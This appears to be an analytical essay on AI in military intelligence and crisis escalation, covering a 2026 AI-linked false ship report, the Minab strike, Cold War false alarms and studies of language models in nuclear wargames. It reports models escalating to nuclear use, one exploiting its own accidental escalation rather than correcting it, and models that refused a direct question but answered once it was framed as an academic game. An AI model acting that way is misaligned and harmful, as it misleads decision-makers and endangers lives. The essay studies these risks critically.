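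A human check caught the error, which is a point in favour of having one. But it came just before the operation, after the analyst and an unknown number of readers had missed the error. It isn't clear what prompted officials to look again. The military had a working safeguard, though a late one, if a rule required them to re-examine the evidence before any boarding, but it was just lucky if one officer happened to feel suspicious. The Maritime Executive calls the episode merely a misuse of resources because officials caught the error in time. It also notes that CNN's sources knew of earlier comparable errors, and nobody has published a count of those.

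### What rests on four anonymous sources

CNN attributed the story to four unnamed people familiar with the episode. In the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. The most quoted words, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", came from one person. A boarding might have led to fighting with China, but the second phrase is that person's judgment of the risk.

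CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also didn't specify where the ship was going (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026) or establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system (Feng, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, 2026). Of these missing details, the cargo matters most for judging the chatbot. If the ship carried industrial pumps that a nuclear program could also use, a human specialist might have made the same mistake, but if it carried furniture, the chatbot's answer was much worse.

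Officials have added little. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story writes that they declined to comment. US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP. Coverage over the next three days contains no confirmation or denial from a named US official. Feng, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese academic and an industry expert but no government statement.

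The outline of the story is probably right, since four people agreed on it and the Pentagon did not deny it when it had the chance. But the four may have learned of the episode from the same internal account, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

### How rewriting removes uncertainty

News coverage of the ship shows how details change when people rewrite a text. The Jerusalem Post published *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* within a day of CNN's story, and Feng's article came out two days after CNN's. Both writers appear to have worked from CNN's account.

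| Detail | CNN | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the report "entirely false" | One source | CNN's "sources" (Feng) |
| Who said aircraft were in the air | One of the two people who described the boarding party, and another source | The two people who had not described the boarding party (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Who discovered the use of AI | Officials | A special operations analyst (The Jerusalem Post) |

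The first two changes make the story look better confirmed than it was. CNN cites one person for both the boarding party and the aircraft, while the Jerusalem Post cites two separate pairs of people. *Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a newsletter by Brittiney V (2026), counts a fifth source. The planned action also became more aggressive. CNN described preparations to board a ship, but TechSpot wrote in the subheading of *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* that the military nearly attacked it.

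These writers could have made the mistake without being dishonest or even especially careless. "One of those sources and another source" is an awkward phrase, and anyone shortening it will be tempted to tidy it up. Intelligence staff face the same temptation whenever they cut a long assessment to a paragraph and then to a line on a slide.

When people summarise a report, the first words they cut are often the ones that express doubt. Imagine that an analyst is 80% sure that a line in a manifest refers to vacuum pumps. If it does, the analyst is 80% sure that the pumps are of a type suited to enriching uranium, and if they are, 80% sure that the buyer is a weapons program. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. An editor might reasonably summarise each step as "probably". But a summary that reads "ship carrying pumps for nuclear weapons program" states as fact a claim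 that is almost as likely to be false as true, and the next reader cannot tell from it that the chance was only 51%.

A chatbot can remove doubt in the same way when it rewrites notes as a report, or it may leave doubt out of its original answer. Nobody has published the Chinese ship chatbot's answer or the report based on it, so it is unclear at which step any uncertainty disappeared. Working conditions may make the problem worse. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder for analysts to hold back from a conclusion. A clear statement is quicker to write and easier to read than a qualified one.

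### A familiar format

Political leaders and commanders rely on intelligence reports because they can't collect and interpret the information themselves. Martin, in *ai and expertise*, describes this as delegation. A military planner cannot personally observe an enemy's missiles, so other people gather the information and make sense of it. Readers who have delegated this work must judge a report's quality by indirect signs, such as which organisation issued it, how it describes its sources and whether it follows the usual format.

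A chatbot can produce fluent prose and the usual report format in seconds, so both are now weak evidence that someone checked the analysis. Readers may take a while to adjust. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis of the Chinese ship look like a conventional intelligence product. This is uncertain, because no commander has explained publicly why the report was convincing.

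Its content may also have seemed plausible. US forces were fighting Iran. Brittiney V cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese parts bound for Iran's missile program. An officer who knew of that seizure would have found another suspicious Chinese cargo easy to believe.

Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. The same could happen to an analyst. Asking a chatbot whether any item on a manifest could be for a nuclear program already suggests an answer, and readers of the finished report won't see the question. The analyst's question in this case is not public.

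### Source tracing

Source tracing means being able to follow each claim in a report back to the evidence it came from. Here is what it might have looked like for a report like the one on the Chinese ship, with invented details:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ship left port on 3 April | Port authority record |
| It is carrying 40 vacuum pumps | Manifest, line 12 |
| The pumps are for a nuclear weapons program | Chatbot's inference, no document |

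A commander who saw the third row would know which claim to question. An ordinary paragraph could present all three claims in equally confident sentences, and the two that are easy to confirm would make the other more believable.

Combining sources makes it harder to trace a finding to its origin. If a chatbot merges a public shipping record with an intercepted call, its conclusion may not appear in either, so someone has to check the reasoning as well as the documents. Secrecy also makes tracing harder, because agencies restrict access to raw intercepts to protect how they obtained them. A reader without access may see only a note that the information comes from a sensitive source. It helps if the chatbot lists its sources, but a link to a real document doesn't prove that the document supports the claim.

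A claim can also be fully traceable and still be false, because the evidence behind it is wrong or out of date. Tracing shows a reader which evidence to check, but someone still has to check it. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for these checks across the US military and intelligence agencies, which use different AI systems under different safety procedures.

### One report counted three times

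Analysts traditionally guard against a bad source by looking for a second one. For AI, an industry expert whom Feng quotes also recommends checking information against multiple sources. This works only if the sources are independent. If they all repeat the same false finding, checking them makes the error more convincing.

How much more can be calculated with a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose reports of nuclear components appear for 50% of ships that carry them and for 5% of ships that don't. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 5, or 10. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

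odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the staff initially think there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, which is odds of 1 to 99. If one report multiplies those odds by 10, they become 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The claim is now much more likely than before, but still probably false.

Suppose the finding also appears in a daily summary and in a database entry about the ship. An officer who mistakes the three for separate reports will multiply the odds by 10 three times, reaching 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

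| Reports treated as separate | Probability that the ship carries components |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

If the second and third items only repeat the first, the probability is still 9%. Once the first report exists, the summary and the database entry will follow whether the claim is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they leave the odds unchanged. Many cases fall between repetition and full independence. A second analyst who studied the same intercept afresh might add a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability from 9% to 17%.

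The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only one ship in 10,000 carried such components, triple counting would raise the probability to just 9%. But officers in a war with Iran who knew about earlier shipments might have had good reason to start with a higher estimate.

Failing to count separate reports is also a mistake. If a dock worker, an intercept and a satellite image each pointed independently to nuclear components, and each had a likelihood ratio of 10, the staff should be 91% confident in the claim. Someone who dismissed the reports as repetition would let the ship go. Staff can tell the two situations apart only by tracing the reports to their origins.

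Nothing public suggests that anyone counted the Chinese ship report more than once, and one report may have been enough. But chatbots that search an agency's own files could make double counting more common. An analyst who asks one about a ship may get an answer that looks thoroughly researched because it cites a report, a summary and a database entry, even though all three derive from an earlier chatbot answer.

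### Five reviewers who miss the same error

Agencies could respond to such errors by adding reviewers. If five people check a report independently and each catches half of the errors, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

But suppose that all five read the same AI summary instead of the underlying evidence. Half of the errors leave a visible oddity in the summary, such as an impossible date, that every reviewer notices, while the rest leave no trace. Each reviewer still catches half of the errors, but they all catch the same half, so 50% get through. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show no difference between this team and the independent one.

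These are correlated errors, meaning mistakes that people or systems make together because they share data, models or assumptions. Real teams will usually be partly correlated. Let q be the share of errors on which the reviewers either all succeed or all fail because they share a summary. They judge the rest independently. With n reviewers who each catch half of the errors, the share that gets through is

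q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.5ⁿ.

| Share of errors judged from the shared summary (q) | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Doubling the number of reviewers nearly eliminates the errors that they judge independently, but doesn't reduce the others. If q is 20%, at least 10% of errors will get through regardless of the number of reviewers. A team with that problem would catch more errors by giving one reviewer the original manifest than by adding five more people who read the summary.

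Reviewers who know about each other may also do less work, as when an officer on the Vincennes passed on a colleague's false report unchecked. A reader who sees four earlier approvals has little reason to look closely. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress two days before CNN's story that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The arithmetic supports their warning, which applies to five approvals almost as much as to one if all five depend on the same summary.

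### The school in Minab

The Chinese ship report was a new, false claim that spread too easily. In Minab, a city in southeastern Iran, an old claim stayed in use because the correction didn't spread.

In late February 2026, at the start of the war, a missile hit an elementary school there. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, writes that the United States had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The imagery was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

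The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, did not address them directly and referred instead to the thorough work of its analysts.

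The Decoder reports an estimate of 120 children killed, while TechSpot reports 168 people killed, mostly children. Both figures could be right, since the first counts only children, but neither outlet says who counted the deaths.

AI's role in the strike is much less clear than some headlines imply. Reporters have established that the US military used AI in the campaign. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the opening air attack used tools from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude was part of the Maven system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that the school was one of those targets. TechSpot writes only that AI targeting based on outdated information may have contributed.

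The documented failures could have happened without AI. According to Military Times, CNN reported that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, citing people briefed on preliminary findings. A human planner who used that information would have made the same mistake. AI could still have contributed by proposing the site, or by producing targets so fast that staff had little time for each. Military Times reports that a central question in the inquiries is whether a person verified the target, and that officials have not yet answered it.

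The repeated reviews may have had correlated errors. If each reviewer compared the building with the same old entry, several reviews would have provided little more protection than one. The available accounts don't include what the reviewers looked at, so this is only a possibility.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Some targeting experts see AI as part of the answer. Software could have flagged the school for a person to examine by comparing each target with a public map, which would have been useful because it came from outside the military's own database. The Pentagon has since announced changes in that direction.

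### Iraq's supposed weapons and what AI changes

Intelligence agencies made these mistakes long before chatbots existed. In 2002 and 2003, American officials claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency spread his information through nearly 100 reports.

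When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four human sources. One of the others was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator nine months earlier. The agency had issued a warning, but as in Minab, the correction didn't reach the people who needed it. Analysts went on using the original report because the agency hadn't withdrawn it.

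Two American inquiries described the other mechanisms almost exactly. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that analysts had built some judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty of those earlier judgments, a practice it called "layering". A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that a "drumbeat of repetition" in daily briefings had given the impression of many confirming reports when there were very few sources.

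This history is a strong reason not to treat the Chinese ship case as a new kind of failure. It also shows that a slow process does little to stop a false claim. Curveball's reports circulated for about three years before the invasion, and the claim survived even though some intelligence officers doubted him. The ship report, by contrast, failed its first serious examination.

AI makes some old mistakes easier, including acting too quickly. According to Brittiney V's newsletter, one of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The newsletter is a weak source for the quotation, but the point is sensible. If drafting a report takes minutes instead of a day, an analyst has less time for second thoughts and a colleague has less time to object. TechSpot, citing CNN, reports that analysts face growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster.

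The more reports there are, the harder it is to trace a finding to its source. The Defense Intelligence Agency took about 20 months to issue nearly 100 reports from one informant. One analyst with a chatbot could draft as many in a week, and other analysts' chatbots could summarise them the same afternoon. Readers would have no more time than before to discover that the reports share a source. Software could help by grouping reports by source, but only if the reports record their sources.

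Intelligence can be well edited and still wrong, as it was on Iraq. But polished writing used to take effort, and an analyst with a half-formed idea might not have bothered to write it up. AI removes that small obstacle, so more weak ideas can look finished.

Agencies may also lose some of their ability to disagree with each other. In 2002, the CIA believed Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department argued, correctly, that they were probably for rockets. The experts were able to dissent because they had their own expertise and reached their own conclusion, though their dissent did not prevent the war. TechSpot reported that an official told CNN a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. Two agencies could therefore use systems with different names but the same underlying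 model, and mistake a shared error for independent agreement.

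## How a false assessment can lead to unintended escalation

When a government acts on a false assessment of another armed state, that state will react. Each government then has to interpret the other's moves, often quickly and with little trust. Most false assessments have no serious consequences, but a few could start a conflict that neither side intended.

### A mistaken boarding

Suppose analysts in country A wrongly report that a merchant ship from country B is carrying missile parts to A's enemy. The ship is actually carrying cement. The crisis could grow like this:

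| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | A's commanders read the report and believe it | An analyst opens the cargo manifest |
| 2. Preparation | A sends a destroyer to intercept the ship | A rule requires someone to re-examine the evidence before any boarding |
| 3. Observation | B sees the destroyer turn towards its ship and doesn't know why | A tells B what it suspects and asks to inspect the cargo |
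| 4. Counter-move | B sends a frigate to escort the ship | B explains that the frigate is only an escort |
| 5. Confirmation | A's staff conclude that nobody would send a frigate to protect cement | An officer asks whether B would have sent it anyway |
| 6. Boarding | A's marines board the ship and shoot a sailor | The commander waits until the ship reaches port |
| 7. Wider conflict | B moves its coastal missile launchers out of their bases, and A prepares to strike them first | The two leaders talk, and A admits its mistake |

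The report about the cargo is the only false information in this story. B's frigate really is there, and the launchers have moved. Better sensors wouldn't help A after the first step, because its staff are misinterpreting things they have seen correctly.

B sent the frigate because of A's destroyer, and would have done the same for a cargo of cement. The escort is therefore about as likely without missile parts on board as with them (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and A's staff should be no more confident than before. They could easily overlook B's reason, because they know that their destroyer threatens only smugglers. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described such spirals, in which two states misjudge each other's intentions and become hostile from a fairly harmless start.

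Escalation becomes harder to stop with each step. At first, an analyst can catch the mistake by reading the ship's manifest, which takes a few minutes and requires no one's permission. By the last step, stopping requires A's leaders to admit that a sailor died because of a mistake about a cargo of cement, and B's leaders to believe them. The American operation against a Chinese ship in 2026 had reached the second step when officials called it off.

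The shooting is accidental escalation because it results from a mistake. A strike on the launchers could also cause inadvertent escalation. If B keeps nuclear missiles on launchers of the same type, A might destroy part of B's nuclear force while believing it was only protecting its ships.

### How AI failures can feed a crisis

CSET describes three ways AI failures could cause escalation. In the first, a state uses AI in an attack, or interferes with an opponent's AI, and causes failures that it didn't foresee. For example, state A's hackers might corrupt state B's ship-tracking software to hide one destroyer, without knowing that the software also supplies data to B's air defences. CSET classes this as accidental escalation.

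Second, an AI system can give decision-makers false information because it is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to the problem. CSET calls the result inadvertent escalation. The categories overlap, since the boarding described above starts with both false information of this kind and a mistake.

The third pathway leads to deliberate escalation. If B discovers that someone has tampered with its missile-warning software, it can't be sure whether its other systems still work. Leaders who expect a war anyway may decide to use their weapons while they still can. This could happen even if the tampering did no damage.

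All three follow from a dilemma that CSET identifies. Leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but then face a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail.

AI can also contribute to escalation when it works properly, by leaving people less time to think. Garcia's *AI in military decision-making* warns that leaders of nuclear-armed states might feel compelled to authorise responses in advance, before they understand what is happening. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists compressed decision time among the risks of AI, but also lists expanded decision time among its benefits. If software detects a launch five minutes sooner, leaders have five more minutes to check the warning, unless planners also expect a decision five minutes sooner.

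Nuclear decisions can depend on AI that has no formal connection to nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He was more worried about AI in ordinary intelligence work, because a chatbot's summary of troop movements could shape a president's view of a crisis without the president knowing that AI was involved. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise doesn't cover the analysis that leads up to it.

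### The training tape of 1979

During the Cold War, computer systems in both the United States and the Soviet Union gave false warnings of nuclear attack. These systems were not AI in the modern sense, but the officers on duty had to decide whether to trust the warnings, with far more at stake than someone reviewing an AI alert today.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles (UPI, 2019). A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The system then sent the simulated attack to other command centres as if it were real.

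A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive. American missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation. Staff had also contacted radar sites, which had detected no attack. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

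The makers of the tape had designed it to look like a real attack, so the officers could not have found the error by studying their screens more closely. They needed evidence that didn't pass through the faulty computer. Even afterwards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the Pentagon's investigator could not reproduce the way the tape's data had reached the main warning centres.

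The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Jimmy Carter a secret message about the danger of such errors. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Brezhnev insisted that states must exclude them completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". The message shows that a false alarm on one side can quickly worry the other. Brezhnev may have learned of the alarm from newspapers, though, so Soviet forces may not have noticed the American preparations at the time.

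### The faulty component of 1980

NORAD's computers produced three false warnings within two weeks in 1980. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, traced all three to one component. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and staff immediately recognised it as an anomaly.

The second false alarm, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. According to The Black Vault, screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, and officers suspected an error because real missiles don't disappear and return. The satellites and radars had detected no attack. Bomber crews still started their engines, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* reported that one aircraft took off from Hawaii. The Harvard Crimson, drawing on a Senate investigation, wrote that the Pacific Command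 aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. His confirmation was correct but reached the Pacific too late to prevent the take-off.

Engineers then changed the program to recognise the same fault. When a similar error occurred on 6 June, the new code didn't identify it immediately, and some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

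In the best-known story from these alarms, an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States was about to launch missiles, and some people think later writers have exaggerated the danger. Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data, as Time reported when the memo became public. An opinion article in Warrior Maven points out that, according to the Senate investigation, officers had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the most serious of their emergency calls. There is less reason to be confident about how the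 Soviet Union might have interpreted American bombers starting their engines.

Frequent false alarms can also make people careless. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

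Petrov had less independent evidence than the Americans did in 1979. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but missiles would not yet have come over their horizon. He was far from certain, but by his own later account he doubted the warning because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month.

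Petrov's case shows that a person can use knowledge the machine lacks, in his case about how a nuclear war would probably begin. But his decision also depended on distrust of a new system, and some invented numbers show how much that could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 10,000, and the system was certain to detect one. If the system also gave a false alarm on one night in 100, an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of a real attack. If a system with a long and excellent record gave a false alarm on only one night in 100,000, the chance would be about 91%.

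Petrov's point about the five missiles would still lower the probability of a real attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the probability falls from 91% to about 17%. Few generals would ignore a 17% chance of a nuclear attack, so an equally thoughtful officer with a more reliable system might, with good reason, have passed the warning on as real.

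The case is also only one man's decision. Petrov believed that some of his colleagues, whose training was more strictly military, might have reported an attack. His decision supports having a person in his position, but we can infer little from it about how often such a person would catch an error. The case is better evidence for giving that person a second source of information that the first system can't affect.

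### How small risks add up

Warning centres routinely handled ambiguous signals. In March 1980, American officers held an emergency call because the possible path of a Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Duty officers also assessed dozens of Soviet test launches and quickly dismissed most of them, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

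Even a small chance of acting on a false alert adds up if false alerts are common. If a staff has a 1% chance of acting on each one, it has about an 18% chance of acting on at least one in 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰).

| False alerts | Chance of acting on each | Chance of at least one action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |

The system in the last row produces a quarter as many false alerts as the one in the first row. Its staff trust it more and act on one false alert in 20, so the overall risk goes up. The system would reduce the risk only if staff acted on fewer than about one false alert in 25.

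A mistaken action would not necessarily lead to fighting. If one in 50 did, the 18% chance of a mistaken action would become about a 0.4% chance of fighting. The calculation also assumes that the alerts are independent. If one commander in ten acted on 10% of false alerts and the others never did, the average would still be 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen commander would act on at least one of 20 false alerts would fall to about 9%.

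None of the five alarms described here led to a nuclear launch, but that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 45% per alarm. The real chance was surely much lower, but the evidence for this comes from the procedures Brown described and the separate sensors officers could consult, rather than from the five outcomes.

### Wargames played by language models

Nuclear crises are rare, so researchers study them with wargames, in which players take the roles of leaders in a fictional conflict. Since 2024, several teams have used language models as players.

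*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. When a simulation began peacefully, 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, or about one per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm took nuclear actions 7% of the time.

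*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) presented the same Taiwan Strait crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three models that simulated such teams. Partway through, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire until fired upon, but two of them were also more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. The results were therefore mixed, although later papers sometimes cite the study as showing that models are simply more aggressive than experts.

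The models were poor at imitating individual people. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. GPT-3.5 also fired at Chinese vessels more often after it received the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are now very old models, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each of 329 turns, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation.

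| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents. In one, it had chosen strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents instead of correcting the misunderstanding. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably.

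GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

The rules probably encouraged some of this. Territory shifted towards whichever side escalated more, so escalation was often a good way to win. The results also come from only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that played.

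*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test and found much less nuclear escalation. It asked eight models what a real nuclear-armed state should do in 76 crisis scenarios, repeating every question five times. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended a strike less than 2% of the time. The contrast with Payne's 95% suggests that the design of a game can affect the results as much as the choice of model, although the two percentages measure different things.

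The models' answers to the same question also varied. For 24% of the questions, on average, a model recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others, so a staff that asked again might get different advice. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, because states have different nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited.

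*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Refusals are a weak safeguard, because several models in the same experiment refused to say whether they would launch a strike when asked directly, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

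There is also evidence that users can make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted the 2024 game of Rivera and colleagues for a small model from Mistral. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. These changes are easy to make and worth trying, but the study tested only one model. It also didn't measure whether the countries the model played achieved their goals, which matters because a country that never escalates might fail to deter an attack.

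### What the games show about people advised by models

A government would most likely use a language model as an adviser to a person in charge, but none of these games tested that arrangement. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models and not about the people who would decide in a real crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but contain less on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

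A president can reject a model's advice. The cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues usually did, though identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from managing a crisis. Advice can matter even if nobody follows it. If a model often lists a nuclear threat as an option, advisers may discuss threats that nobody would otherwise have raised. Jensen and colleagues worry that this could make such threats seem normal.

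A better experiment would give many teams of experts the same crisis. Some would work without AI, some with a model that tends to recommend force, and some with a more cautious one. If the teams using the model that tends to recommend force escalated more, that would be good evidence that a model's recommendations affect people's decisions. Until someone does this, the games are most useful for finding models that a government shouldn't use as advisers.

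### How AI could make a crisis safer

Many crises get worse because leaders know too little, and AI could help with that. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it could make nuclear weapons more secure against accidents, give leaders more time and help them de-escalate. Shanahan adds that it could improve early warning, make tracking of an opponent's forces more consistent and improve checks on arms control agreements.

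Past false alarms support some of these hopes. A system that compared every warning with separate satellite and radar data might have rejected the 1979 alarm in seconds, before any bomber crew boarded. Faster communication might have kept the aircraft in Hawaii on the ground. In the boarding scenario, software could show A's staff that B's frigate left port only after A's destroyer changed course, which would correct their misreading.

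But better information doesn't always make both sides safer. States hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. Shanahan warns that AI able to find those submarines could tempt one side to strike first and make the other fear that it will. He concludes that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

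Leaders also have strong reasons to stop escalating. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew for 11 days. Each government could have treated the collision as an attack, but the United States sent a letter saying that it was very sorry, and China released the crew. Each side made a concession, which no model did in any of Payne's games.

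The two governments had days to work this out, though, and were talking to each other. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. According to the Pentagon, China declined.

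## Ways to keep human checks effective after trust is established

A false report is easiest to stop before anyone has acted on it. The Pentagon responded to CNN's story about the Chinese ship by defending its "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). But even people who intend to be rigorous gradually pay less attention to reliable software. The more promising remedies change what reviewers see and when, and let a unit measure how much its reviewers miss.

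### Judging before seeing the software's answer

An analyst can record a judgment before seeing the software's. For a satellite image, this may only mean ticking "launcher", "lorry" or "can't tell". Having to open the image to answer guards against weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence. The unit also gets a record of disagreements, which it needs to work out whether its reviewers' objections are usually right.

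In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people swapped ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for instance by asking for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. They didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective designs least.

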